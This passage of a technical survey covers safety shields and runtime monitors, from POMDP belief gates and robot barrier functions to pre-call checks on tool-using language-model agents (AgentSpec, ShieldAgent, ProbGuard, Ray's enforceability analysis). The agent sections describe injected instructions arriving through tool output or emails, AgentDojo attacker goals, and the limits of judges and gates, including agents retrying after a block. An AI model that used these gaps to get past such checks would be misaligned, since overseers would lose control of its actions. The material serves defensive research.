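- An offline shield starts with only the safest actions and goes through a log of earlier choices. It adds a choice if even the most dangerous policy it would then permit meets the limit. The result depends on the order of the log, because an unimportant choice early on can use up risk that a later one needs.
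- An online shield does the same with choices from its own runs, updating after each run. It therefore blocks every new risky choice the first time.
- A memoryless shield decides from the current state alone. It needs less data but usually has to be stricter.

The online shield must not update during a run. If it did, it would permit the fatal action in whichever room the agent had entered, because permitting it in that one room is safe. The agent could then take the fatal action in every run.

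The offline, online and memoryless shields all guarantee that the probability of failure over the whole run stays within the limit, while the per-step shield limits how much risk each choice may add. The table shows some results for a "greedy" agent, which ignores safety. In each cell with two numbers, the first is the probability of failure and the second is the share of the agent's actions that the shield permitted.

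| Model | Limit | No shield | Absolute | Per-step | Online | Offline | Memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management | 5% | 47.9% | 0% / 77% | 47.9% / 100% | 4.7% / 84% | 5.0% / 85% | 4.4% / 84% |
| Drone, smaller grid | 20% | 24.0% | 0% / 21% | 24.0% / 100% | 16.0% / 54% | 20.0% / 66% | 5.4% / 24% |
| Drone, larger grid | 5% | 91.2% | 0% / 16% | 0% / 16% | 5.0% / 25% | 5.0% / 26% | 0% / 16% |
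| Drone, larger grid | 20% | 91.2% | 0% / 16% | 13.9% / 92% | 19.7% / 73% | 20.0% / 74% | 0% / 16% |

The per-step shield often behaved either like an absolute shield or like no shield at all. In the last row it did better than the shields with guarantees, but its design didn't ensure this. The shields with guarantees also restricted agents that didn't need a shield. On the smaller drone grid, a cautious agent failed only 1.4% of the time, far below the 20% limit, but the offline shield still blocked about 15% of its choices.

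The computation was manageable, with even the slowest shield checking about 700 choices per second and none needing more than 500 MB of extra memory. In most cases, an offline shield came close to its final permissiveness after 40,000 steps of data.

### From visible states to beliefs

All these results are for fully observed models with known probabilities. When the state is hidden, a shield would have to work with histories of actions and observations. The offline method could still add one history at a time, but for each one it needs the lowest risk the agent can achieve afterward. For a POMDP, no algorithm can always determine whether this risk is below a given threshold, and the known way to approximate it can be extremely slow. The lowest risk for an agent that sees the full state can't be used instead, because in the two-door example it is always zero.

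A practical solution would be to use a finite-state controller as the backup policy. The designers can compute its failure probability x(s, n) from every state s and memory setting n in advance. At runtime, its risk under a belief b is then just a weighted average:

risk(b, n) = Σₛ b(s) x(s, n)

This risk is never lower than the lowest achievable risk, so the shield stays safe, but a poor backup policy would make it stricter than necessary. In the two-door example, the backup policy can be to keep listening, which carries no risk.

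A limit on the whole run would then permit some choices that a limit on the belief forbids. With a tolerance of 2%, the gate never lets the agent open a door after a lead of two, because the risk is 3.0%. A whole-run shield with the same limit could permit this when the first two sounds both come from the left and require a lead of three in all other cases, for a total risk of about 1.5%. As with the two rooms, the shield could not also permit opening a door when the first two sounds both come from the right, because the total risk would then exceed 2%.

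### A belief gate inside a planner

Existing methods for hidden states mostly give weaker guarantees. *Risk-aware shielding of Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning policies* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2023) adds a belief gate to the planner POMCP. An expert writes a rule with unknown numbers, such as "open a door only if the probability that it is safe is at least x", and can require x to be at least 0.9. A solver then picks the values that make the rule fit as many of the planner's past decisions as possible.

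They tested this on the tiger problem with a listening accuracy of 85%. The solver found a threshold of 0.966 from the decisions of a badly tuned planner that often opened doors too early, which amounts to waiting for a lead of two. The planner earned −4.2 points per game without the shield and 3.7 with it, the same as a well-tuned planner. In another test, a robot had to recharge before its battery ran out. A badly tuned planner ran out of energy in 11 of 100 runs, and the shield raised its average reward from 30 to 43. Most of the results for shielded planners are rewards, not failure rates.

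The guarantee covers at most a single step, because Mazzi and colleagues define risk as the probability that the next action leads to a bad state. They contrast this with chance-constrained POMDPs, which limit the risk over a sequence of steps. The shield also permits an action if the belief is close to one that satisfies the rule. This makes no difference in the tiger problem, where the agent's confidence jumps from 85% to 97%, but in other problems the shield can allow actions whose risk is slightly above the limit.

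The rules can also be too loose. In a third test, a robot chose its speed on a path with hidden obstacles, and the risk of a collision at high speed was supposed to stay below 5%. The solver's rule permits high speed if the segment is clear with probability at least 91%, or if it is heavily obstructed with probability at most 1.1%. The second condition also permits high speed when the robot knows that the segment is lightly obstructed, where the risk of a collision is 11%. The solver had checked the 5% limit for only one belief, where both probabilities equal their thresholds.

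### Keeping a robot's belief within bounds

Robots usually have continuous positions and estimate them with a Kalman filter, which represents the belief as a normal distribution. A normal distribution gives every position some probability, so the robot can never rule out a collision completely. Vahs, Pek and Tumova (2023), in *Belief Control Barrier Functions for Risk-aware Control*, therefore limit its probability. Suppose a drone must stay below position 2 with probability 90%. If its estimated position is μ and the standard deviation is σ, the requirement is

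μ + 1.28σ ≤ 2

A barrier function measures how far the belief is from breaking this requirement. At each moment, the method changes the drone's controls as little as possible while ensuring that this distance cannot fall below zero. As σ grows, the drone has to stay farther from the wall. In one experiment, a drone could measure only its speed, so its position became increasingly uncertain and the drone gradually moved toward the center of its safe area.

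Between measurements, the belief changes predictably and the method can keep it within bounds. A new measurement makes the belief jump. In an example with a 1% risk limit, a single measurement can push the belief out of bounds with probability up to 9%. The drone may still be safe, but its estimated risk is above 1%. An additional safety margin can reduce the probability of leaving the bounds to 1% or less per measurement.

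The guarantee therefore applies to each moment and each measurement, not to a whole run. In the main simulation, the robot received ten measurements per second and took about four seconds to reach its goal. The 1% allowed for each of these roughly 40 measurements adds up, so the probability that the belief goes out of bounds at some point could be as high as about 40%.

In practice, the method did much better than this. In 100 simulations, the robot had no collisions with the extra margin, one without it, and three with each of two other methods. These differences could be due to chance. A real drone also flew through a corridor 20 times without a collision while the noise and frequency of its measurements changed. Calculating a control took less than two milliseconds on average. The guarantee depends on the normal distribution being accurate, but Vahs and colleagues note that it is only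 an approximation for nonlinear systems.

*Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) presents a newer method that guarantees, with high probability, that the true state stays safe throughout a fixed period. The method uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns past prediction errors into a margin for future errors.

### Planning around pedestrians

*Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Sheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same technique to a robot in a crowd. The robot sees the pedestrians but does not know its own exact position. A neural network predicts where each pedestrian will be over the next three steps, and the planner draws a circle around each predicted position. The radius comes from the last 30 prediction errors. To cover 95% of future errors, the method starts with a radius roughly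 equal to the largest of these errors. It then gradually enlarges the circles if pedestrians leave them too often, and shrinks them if pedestrians leave too rarely.

The shield then treats the circles as obstacles and blocks any action that could take the robot into one from any state in its support. It therefore handles the robot's position as an absolute shield would and allows risk only in the predictions about pedestrians. The proof assumes that the planner's sample of possible positions is nearly perfect.

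The guarantee is a long-run average that requires the robot to keep a safe distance at least 95% of the time. A robot could meet it and still come too close to someone once every 20 steps.

The experiments used recorded movements of real pedestrians, with 100 runs for each setting. The table shows the most crowded setting from each of the three datasets. The simple shield uses the predictions without circles around them.

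| Dataset | Pedestrians | Safe time, no shield | Safe time, simple shield | Safe time, full shield | Travel time, no shield | Travel time, full shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | 65 | 87.2% | 94.3% | 96.7% | 21.2 s | 22.6 s |
| Hotel | 55 | 92.1% | 95.7% | 98.2% | 20.2 s | 20.3 s |
| GC | 200 | 89.5% | 93.1% | 95.1% | 39.6 s | 74.3 s |

The full shield reached 95% in every setting and increased the planning time per step only from 0.28 to 0.35 seconds. But in the GC crowd, the robot took almost twice as long to arrive with the shield. Multiplying the averages suggests that the time it spent too close to a pedestrian fell only from about 4.2 to 3.6 seconds per trip, even though the share of unsafe time fell by more than half. On the ETH data, where the shield barely slowed the robot, the unsafe time per trip fell from about 2.7 to 0.7 seconds.

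## When the model is incomplete, learned or wrong

The pedestrian shield adjusts its circles when its predictions are poor, but it still relies on a fixed model of the robot's movements. Every proof, shield and model-based monitor relies on some model. According to *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), a shield guarantees nothing in an environment that breaks the assumptions in its specification. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), which adds a belief tracker to a language model, has the same limitation when its POMDP is wrong.

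A single missing transition can make a model's safety probability wrong. *Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the model has a group of safe states that the system enters with probability 0.9 and can never leave, so the modelled probability of staying safe forever is 0.9. The real system has a transition out of the group. Over unlimited time the system will take it and eventually reach the unsafe state, so the true probability is 0. The model also omits a transition between two states inside the group, but this doesn't affect the probability of staying safe.

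Monitors can fail in the same way. If the model leaves out the possibility that a parked vehicle starts moving, the monitor may compute a risk of zero while the vehicle rolls onto the runway.

### Which errors an absolute shield tolerates

Let T be the true transition table and T′ the designers' version of it. Carr and colleagues prove that a reach-avoid shield computed from T′ is valid in the real world if both tables allow the same transitions:

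T′(s, a, s′) > 0 exactly when T(s, a, s′) > 0

The probabilities themselves can be wrong. For an avoid shield, the condition is weaker:

T′(s, a, s′) > 0 whenever T(s, a, s′) > 0

The designers' model may therefore include transitions that never happen, but it must include every transition that can. Extra transitions make the support larger than necessary, but the true state is still in it, so an action that is safe for the whole support is safe in reality. The driving shield tested in CARLA, for example, assumed that a pedestrian could step in any direction. Extra transitions also make the shield stricter, so it may block harmless actions.

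A reach-avoid guarantee can fail when the model contains transitions that the real environment lacks, because the path to the goal may depend on one of them. For example, if a gate sometimes opens in the model but has rusted shut in reality, the shield lets the agent wait at the gate forever.

A guarantee with a threshold, such as a failure probability of at most 1%, also needs accurate probabilities.

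| Guarantee | Only the probabilities are wrong | The model has extra transitions | The model misses transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid shield | holds | holds, but may be stricter | can fail |
| Reach-avoid shield | holds | avoids bad states, but may never reach the goal | can fail |
| Threshold on risk | can fail | can fail | can fail |

The two-door example shows the difference. In version B, suppose listening reveals the tiger's side with probability 0.05 instead of the modeled 0.5. The shield is still correct, but the agent has to listen 20 times on average instead of twice. In version A, suppose the true listening accuracy is 0.80 but the model uses 0.85. A belief gate with a tolerance of 1% will still let the agent open a door after a lead of three, because it calculates a risk of 0.55% when the true risk is 1.5%.

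### One false sound

Carr and colleagues assume that the observation model is correct. This assumption matters in Version B, where the designers believe that the agent never hears the tiger on the wrong side. Suppose that one sound in 50 actually comes from the wrong side, so that each attempt to listen gives a correct sound with probability 0.49, a false one with probability 0.01, and silence with probability 0.5.

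The tiger is on the left, but the agent hears it on the right. The shield removes "tiger left" from the support, which leaves {tiger right}. It then permits opening the left door, where the tiger is, and blocks the safe right door. An agent that acts on the first sound is eaten with probability 2%, although the shield was supposed to make this impossible. Over 100 games, the probability of being eaten at least once is 87%.

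This amounts to a missing transition. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes how to move uncertainty about observations into the transitions by enlarging the set of states. If the state includes the latest sound, the designers' model has no transition to "tiger left, sound from the right", but the real world has one.

Adding the false sound to the model makes the shield safe again but useless, because the support never shrinks, as in version A. A belief gate with correct probabilities and a 1% tolerance would let the agent open a door after two sounds from one side and none from the other, at which point the risk is 0.04%.

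### Policies for uncertain probabilities

Designers who do not know the exact probabilities can give each one a range and look for a policy that does well even for the worst values. A model with such ranges is a robust POMDP, which is at least as hard to solve as an ordinary one. The method in *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (2024) alternates between picking an unfavorable model within the ranges and finding a finite-state controller for it.

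Probability ranges do not protect against transitions that are missing from the model. That paper's definition gives each transition either a range of positive probabilities or, if the designers believe it does not exist, a probability of exactly zero. The lists of candidate models that Hudák and colleagues use have a similar limit.

It also matters whether the unknown probabilities can change during a run. If they are fixed, the agent's observations gradually reveal them. If they can change at every step, what the agent has learned may no longer apply. The two assumptions often lead to the same worst case when the agent sees the state, but according to the survey, they can differ in robust POMDPs.

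Designers who already have a policy may want to know how much error it can tolerate. In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) look for the largest deviation δ in the observation probabilities that keeps the policy's value above a chosen threshold. The worst-case value never rises as δ grows, so a program can find the largest δ by repeatedly halving an interval. For a finite-state controller, this takes polynomial time if the error may vary with the agent's history, and at most exponential time if the error is fixed. Their programs handled models with tens of thousands of states.

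The same calculation can be done by hand for version A. If the designers accept a 5% risk from the controller that waits for a lead of two, listening accuracy can fall from 0.85 to about 0.813 before the risk exceeds that limit. This margin of less than four percentage points is small for a sensor that gets dirty or wears out.

### Learning a monitor from simulated runs

When the probabilities are unknown, a program can estimate them from data. Skurka and colleagues do this for monitors, using simulated runs that record the true states. They learn an interval hidden Markov model, in which the state changes at random, the monitor receives only noisy observations, and each transition probability has a lower and an upper bound.

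Each interval starts out very wide and narrows as data arrive. Suppose a transition starts with the interval 0.05 to 0.95, and the program gives these bounds the weight of ten observations. The simulated runs then visit the state 100 times and take the transition 30 times. The new bounds are

lower: (10 × 0.05 + 30) / (10 + 100) ≈ 0.28

upper: (10 × 0.95 + 30) / (10 + 100) ≈ 0.36

If the data contradict the old interval, the program gives the contradicted bound less weight. States that the runs rarely visit keep wide intervals.

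At runtime, the monitor computes the trace risk for the most dangerous probabilities within the intervals. It does so in polynomial time by unrolling the model along the trace. Skurka and colleagues call a monitor cautious if, for every trace, it reports at least as much risk as an ideal monitor that uses the true model. They prove that their monitor is cautious if all the true probabilities lie within the learned intervals.

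The learning method does not guarantee this condition after a finite amount of data, because it only ensures that the intervals converge to the truth as the data grow without limit. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* includes in its comparison another method, which uses a statistical bound called Hoeffding's inequality to produce intervals that contain the truth with a chosen probability. For a transition seen 30 times in 100 visits and a 1% chance of error, the interval is about 0.14 to 0.46. The guarantee requires a much wider interval, which leads to more false alarms when the interval is used in a monitor.

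Both methods also require knowing in advance which states exist and which transitions are possible. Skurka and colleagues suggest deriving the transitions from domain knowledge, such as Newtonian physics.

### How well the learned monitors worked

Skurka and colleagues tested their monitors on airport landings, a pursuit problem and a game of snakes and ladders. They compared the monitors' missed and false alarms with those of the ideal monitor, which also makes some errors because it cannot see the state.

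On the small and medium models, the interval monitors' false alarms stayed close to the ideal rate, and they missed fewer alarms than the ideal monitor at every threshold on all but one model. The exception was a version of snakes and ladders from which the researchers had removed some state variables. With an incomplete state space, the monitor sometimes underestimated the risk and, at some thresholds, missed more alarms than the ideal monitor.

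Monitors that learned single probabilities instead of intervals were less safe. On one pursuit model, such a monitor underestimated the risk on almost half of the traces, usually by a little. The errors were much larger on a model designed with parts that simulated runs rarely reach. A single estimate from a few runs can be far too low, while an interval from the same runs stays wide, so the reported risk stays high. Two methods that learned to predict risk directly from observations, without a model of the states, were even less accurate.

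The program can use data more efficiently by finding traces where the highest and lowest possible risks are far apart, then starting new simulations from the states those traces may have led to. On one pursuit model, this produced an equally good monitor after exploring about two-thirds as many states, but it made little difference on an airport model.

No method learned a useful monitor for the largest airport models, which have more than 10,000 states. Skurka and colleagues suspect that they stopped learning too early and that collisions were too rare in the simulated runs. This is a serious limitation because a well-designed system should rarely fail, so its simulations will contain few failures to learn from.

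### Shields that learn

A program can also learn the probabilities for a shield while the agent explores. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* does this for agents that can see the state, and recomputes the shield as the estimates improve. Suppose an action leads to disaster with a probability between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the 30% figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses 10% and permits it. The robust shield is safer, but if it blocks too much, the agent never collects the data that would show the action is acceptable.

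Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, build a shield without a model. Their aim is to maximize reward "while never repeating mistakes". Whenever an agent takes a catastrophic action, their program adds the state and the action to a table, and the shield blocks that action in that state from then on. The agent therefore has to make each mistake once before the shield can block it.

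Shperberg and colleagues make three assumptions that they call strong: the states are discrete, the table fits in memory, and the agent learns which action caused the disaster. That action is often difficult to identify. If a car crashes on ice, the cause may have been the speed it chose ten seconds earlier. They suggest finding the cause by running a simulator backward or by asking experts, as investigators do after aviation accidents.

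The agent must also recognize the state when it occurs again. In the experiments, an agent crosses a grid where some tiles may contain lava it cannot see, but it receives a code that identifies the arrangement of the lava (all the very rare arrangements share one code). The two-door agent receives no such code, so it cannot use a rule against opening the left door when the tiger is on the left, because it does not know where the tiger is.

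On the lava grid, only the agent with the table reliably learned the best policy. It never repeated a mistake, while every other algorithm repeated at least one within 200 episodes. One of them made fewer mistakes overall, but only because it learned to barely move. Ten agents sharing a table learned the best policy about ten times faster than agents with separate tables, because a mistake by one kept the others from repeating it. Sharing a table would suit a fleet of cars. But the grid has about 2 × 10²⁵ possible arrangements of lava, so even a large group of agents would keep meeting new ones.

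### Detecting that the model no longer fits

A monitor can also check the model by comparing the model's predictions with what happens. The simplest sign that the model is wrong is an event that is impossible under it. If the agent in version B hears the tiger on the right and later on the left, its support becomes empty, because no state in the model could produce both sounds.

Wrong probabilities are harder to detect, since any single outcome may be due to chance. Henzinger and colleagues score each prediction and compute a range that, with high probability, contains the model's average expected score at all times. Their monitor needs to see the full state. They compared distorted models with the true one on eight systems. When they inverted the probabilities, so that likely events became unlikely, the monitor identified the distorted model as worse after 29 to 52 observations on average.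 When they only added moderate noise, it needed 71 to 105 observations on five systems and was still inconclusive after 1,000 on the other three.

An average score weights every error equally, although some matter much more for safety. Henzinger and colleagues therefore also built a monitor that gives extra weight to chosen transitions, such as those that leave a supposedly inescapable group of safe states.

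In *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) treat the problem as a series of bets against the model. The monitor starts with one unit of money and stakes all it has at every step. It may only place bets that would not make money on average under any probabilities the model allows. It raises an alarm if it reaches 20 units. If the model is right, the chance of this ever happening is at most 5%, however long the run lasts.

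In one of their examples, a robot on a line tries to move right. The model puts its chance of success between 0.65 and 0.85, but an unmodeled wind raises it to 0.95. The monitor can place a bet that multiplies its money by 1.1 if the robot moves right and by 0.4 if it slips left. Under the model, the average multiplier is at most 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995, so the bet is allowed. In the wind, the money grows by about 4.6% per step in the long run and reaches 20 units after about 67 steps.

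A real monitor has no information about the wind, so it spreads its money over many betting rules, and the successful rules come to hold most of it. The monitor's performance depends heavily on which information it uses. Suppose the robot moves left and right equally often. The wind makes one move succeed more often than predicted and the other less often, and these errors cancel out if the monitor uses only the predicted probabilities. A monitor that also uses the robot's position can detect the drift to the right.

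Kurečka and colleagues tested this on 925 combinations of systems, errors and models, with runs of 10,000 steps. They counted only runs in which a reference monitor with access to the true probabilities raised an alarm. Their general-purpose monitor missed 5.0% of these, compared with 15.8% for a monitor based on prediction scores and 21.5% for one that estimates every transition separately. False alarms stayed below 5% in every case. For POMDPs, the same method can predict the next observation instead of the next state.

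Even a perfect monitor of this kind can only detect errors that affect what it observes. In version B with false sounds, each attempt to listen gives silence half the time and a sound from each side a quarter of the time, which is what the designers' model predicts before the first sound. If the agent opens a door after that sound, the first evidence of the error is that the tiger eats the agent. The designers could test the model beforehand by having the agent listen 300 times without opening a door, which would give a 95% chance of at least one false sound that contradicts the true ones.

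### What to do after the alarm

Kurečka and colleagues leave it to a supervisory control system or a human overseer to respond to this kind of alarm. The alarm shows that the model is wrong, so a backup plan that depends on the same model may be unsafe too. The best immediate response is an action that is harmless under every model the designers still consider possible. In the two-door example, the agent can go back to listening, but a plane running out of fuel may have no harmless action available.

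The system can then try to repair its model. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a shield whose specification lists assumptions about the environment separately from requirements on the agent. When an event violates an assumption, a program revises the specification during the run, using a method that infers logical rules from examples. Without this revision, the shield might block useful actions or keep the agent from ever finishing its task. The revision is based on the events seen so far, so later events may violate the revised assumptions too.

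Repairing a model requires knowing which part is wrong, and this is hidden too. *Optimal sequential decision-making for error propagation mitigation in digital twins* (2026) treats the choice of repair as a POMDP. A digital twin is a simulation that runs alongside a physical system and uses its sensor data. If the two diverge, the system's behavior may have changed or a sensor may have become noisy, and each problem needs a different correction. In experiments, the belief identified changes in behavior quickly but noisy sensors only slowly. A policy using this belief applied the wrong correction about 8.7% of the time. A rival method that acted on its current diagnosis was wrong about 63.7% of the time, partly because it mistook most readings from noisy sensors for normal ones and did nothing.

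## Runtime checks on tool-using language-model agents

A language-model agent works in a loop. The model reads a request, picks a tool call such as sending an email or running a program, reads the result and picks the next call. Nobody can write a complete description of the world such an agent acts in, but designers can still add a check that runs before each call.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studies these checks using an assistant that can send emails and transfer money under three policies:

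- It must never email personal information to anyone who is not on an approved list.
- It must never transfer more than a fixed amount to any one recipient in a day.
- After the user revokes its access, it must send nothing further.

### What is hidden

Suppose the user asks the assistant to transfer $100 to Bob. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) point out in *AgentSpec* that Bob may be the user's son or a new employee with the same name. The user's intent is a hidden state, and the request is an observation that fits more than one intent. The effects of a tool call can also be hidden. For example, a booking service may add a fee, or the hotel may cancel the booking a week later.

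The source of an instruction also matters. An instruction to forward a document may come from the user or from an email that the assistant has just opened, and only the user has the authority to give it. Ray tested whether language models that judge tool calls account for the source. The two versions in each of 123 pairs had the same call and the same instruction, but the instruction came from the user in one and from a tool's output in the other. A judge given only the call cannot tell the two versions apart. When the judges also received the source, a model with 0.5 billion parameters gave both versions the same risk score in every pair. One with 3 billion parameters gave the unauthorized version a higher score in 15 pairs and the same score in the rest. One with 7 billion gave it a higher score in 116.

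A POMDP of the whole setting would need states for the contents of inboxes and web pages and for the intentions of everyone involved. Limiting text length makes the number of texts finite, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens still allows 10⁵⁰⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens. The transitions are even harder to specify, because nobody knows how likely a given reply to an email is or can list everything a tool call might do. Even an absolute shield needs a model that includes every possible transition. Current systems therefore track only a few facts that a program can check.

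### Rules checked before each call

AgentSpec is a small language for writing safety rules. Each rule names an event that triggers it, conditions to check and a response. The rule for the transfer to Bob triggers before any transfer, checks whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if not, prompts the user to confirm. Other rules stop the task, run a prepared action or have the language model reconsider its plan.

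Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions of 25 kinds. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these. In 58 of the unflagged cases, the code didn't contain the flaw the instruction asked for. The rules flagged 91% of the other 364 cases. The researchers inspected the flagged programs, judged 58 harmless and let those run.

In a simulated household, an agent without rules carried out up to 79% of the hazardous instructions in a category, such as pouring water onto a laptop. With rules, it carried out none in any of the ten categories, but its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking the rules' conditions took one to three milliseconds, while the agents took 10 to 25 seconds per task.

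The researchers wrote these rules from descriptions of the risks in the tests, so the results are weak evidence of how the rules would handle unanticipated hazards. They also had OpenAI's o1, an older model, write rules from a few examples. In the household tests, o1's rules caught 71% of the hazardous cases. They missed a kettle filled with wine on a stove, and one rule banned all pouring, even to water a plant.

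### Reasoning from written policies

Organizations often already have safety policies, but these are long documents written for people. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses a language model to extract individual rules from such documents and translate them into logic. Before each action, the system retrieves the relevant rules and uses language models and other tools to decide whether each of their conditions is true. A program then uses these results to check the action against the rules.

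Each rule has a learned weight, because some of the extracted rules are inaccurate or unimportant. The system adds up the weights of the rules that hold if the agent acts, does the same for not acting, and turns the two sums into probabilities:

P(act) = exp(sum if acting) / [exp(sum if acting) + exp(sum if not acting)]

The system permits the action if P(act) − P(not act) is at least a chosen tolerance. Suppose the only relevant rule forbids emailing personal information and has weight 2. If the email contains such information, P(act) is 0.12 and P(not act) is 0.88, so with a tolerance of zero the system blocks the email. But if a language model wrongly decides that the email contains no personal information, the rule is satisfied whether or not the email is sent. Both probabilities are then 0.5, so the system allows the email even though the logical check was correct.

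On recorded runs of a web agent, including many that attackers had manipulated, ShieldAgent correctly classified 90% to 92% as safe or unsafe and wrongly flagged 4% to 6% of the safe ones. It took 31 to 34 seconds per run. Asking GPT-4o directly took about six seconds and gave the right answer in 73% to 76% of cases.

Chen and colleagues also had the system check an agent at each step as it worked and return feedback. The share of completed tasks that complied with the policies rose from 23% to 51% on GitLab, a site for software projects, and from 68% to 81% on a map site.

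### Predicting trouble from past runs

A rule that checks one action at a time may trigger too late if the danger builds over several steps. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, give the example of a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Their monitor reduces each situation to three yes-or-no facts: whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long.

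The program counts how often one combination of facts follows another in recorded runs. In the example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next 31 times, which gives a probability of 17%. These estimates form a Markov chain, which the model checker PRISM uses to compute the probability that the agent will stay safe, starting from its current state. If that probability falls below a threshold, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

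The chain treats the three facts as the whole state, so it gives the same risk whenever they are the same, even if something earlier in the run makes danger more likely. A monitor that computes trace risk avoids this by using the whole sequence of observations, but it needs a model of the hidden states.

The table shows results for a household agent that used GPT-4o-mini. A higher threshold makes the monitor stricter.

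| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Add a warning | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest stopping rule prevents most unsafe runs, mainly because it stops most runs before they finish. For every 100 completed tasks, there are 68 unsafe runs without a monitor, 25 with the strictest stopping rule and 29 with warnings. The ratio with warnings is almost as low as with the strictest rule, and the agent completes more than four times as many tasks.

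Computing the probability took 430 milliseconds per decision, or under 50 when the program had stored the results in advance. The model came from only 30 runs per task. For the household tasks, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that they would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs to be 95% confident that the probabilities are within 0.1 of their true values.

The monitor was also tested on a self-driving system that does not use a language model. At a threshold of 0.7, the monitor warned of violations up to 38.7 seconds ahead but raised false alarms in all the safe runs. At 0.3, it raised no false alarms and gave up to 15.8 seconds of warning.

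### Which policies a gate can enforce

Ray asks what such a check could achieve at best. A gate is a shield that sees the actions taken so far and the next proposed action, and must permit or block that action before it takes effect. Ray first assumes that the gate always receives correct answers to a fixed list of questions, such as whether a text contains personal information. The gate must prevent every policy violation without ever interfering with an agent that follows the policy.

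A gate can do both exactly when two conditions hold. First, the policy must be a safety policy, meaning that every violation happens at a definite point in the run. Second, the gate must be able to determine which histories the policy still allows. The gate then tracks the history and blocks any action that would make it forbidden.

The rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment shows why the first condition is necessary. When the agent proposes a payment, a confirmation may still come later, so the gate has to permit the payment. If the confirmation never comes, the agent has broken the rule, but the gate cannot take the payment back. A system that can hold each payment until its confirmation arrives can enforce this rule.

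The daily transfer limit needs one counter for each recipient and day. If the limit is $500 and $450 has already been sent, the gate permits a $50 transfer and blocks a $100 one. The rule about revoked access needs only a record of whether the user has revoked it. The rule about personal information also meets both conditions, but only because Ray assumes that the answers about what each text contains are correct.

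Ray's gate never has to look ahead, because it relies on the assumption that a blocked action has no effect on the outside world and that doing nothing is always safe. Designers of a shield for a rover or an airplane cannot assume this, so they have to compute a winning region. The assumption also excludes policies that inaction can violate, such as a requirement to answer an urgent message within an hour.

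### Checking the rules themselves

Designers may want to know whether a set of rules can ever block anything, since a rule that never applies is probably a mistake. Ray proves that no algorithm can always determine this if the rules can use two counters, raise and lower them, and test whether either is zero. Such rules can simulate Minsky's two-counter machines, which are also used to prove that the threshold question for POMDPs is undecidable. Each action carries out one instruction, and the rules forbid the action that would make the machine halt. The rules can therefore block something exactly when the machine halts.

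These rules are still easy to enforce, because the gate only has to update two counters after each action. The only difficulty is predicting the rules' effects over every possible run.

For spending limits and revoked access, the question is decidable in polynomial space (PSPACE). These rules use counters that only go up, and they compare each counter only with a fixed number. Once a counter passes its limit, its exact value no longer matters, so the algorithm has finitely many cases to consider. It also needs to track only one recipient, because payments to one recipient do not affect another's limit.

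### When the answers may be wrong

A language model often has to decide whether an email contains personal information. It gives each proposed action a risk score, and the gate blocks actions whose score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses, where the gate permits a violation, but increases false blocks of harmless actions. For a single decision, a classical result by Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson gives, for each rate of misses, the lowest rate of false blocks that any rule or combination of rules can achieve with the same information.

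The chance that the gate misses at least one violation grows over a run, just as the risk from single steps accumulates. If it misses each one independently with probability 5%, it has a 40% chance of missing at least one violation out of ten.

Ray had 23 models judge 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents. Of these, 97 were ordinary user tasks and 35 were attackers' goals. A randomly chosen attacker's goal scored higher than a randomly chosen user task 66% to 86% of the time, depending on the judge. Larger models were not consistently better.

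Ray then set each judge's threshold using half of the data, with a statistical method related to the one that sizes the circles around pedestrians. For a target miss rate of 10%, the gate using Gemma-2-9B missed only 1% of violations but blocked 78% of the harmless tasks. For a target of 5%, all 23 gates blocked everything, because the method needs at least 19 known violations for that target and half of the data contained only 17 or 18. The judges also saw only the instructions, without the conversation around them, so the test doesn't show how well they would do with more context. Error rates measured on ordinary examples also don't carry over to attackers who try to mislead a judge.

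### How blocking changes the agent's behavior

The Neyman–Pearson limit applies when the gate's decision does not affect what the agent does next. But an agent may respond to a blocked call by giving up or trying something else. Ray describes two systems that no test on recorded, ungated runs can distinguish, because they behave identically without a gate and have identical judge scores. After a block, one always proposes something harmless, while the other may propose another violation. A gate that must prevent every violation therefore has to keep blocking in the second system but not in the first.

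If designers can specify how the agent responds, the gate can be modeled as an agent in a POMDP with a time limit. Ray works through a small example with at most two proposals. The first scores high with probability 0.4 and low otherwise. It is a violation with probability 0.8 if it scores high and 0.2 if it scores low. If the gate blocks it, the agent makes a second proposal, which gets the same score whatever the first one scored. But the second proposal is a violation with probability 0.6 if the first score was high and only 0.02 if it was low, so a gate that stores the first score can estimate the second proposal's risk much more accurately.

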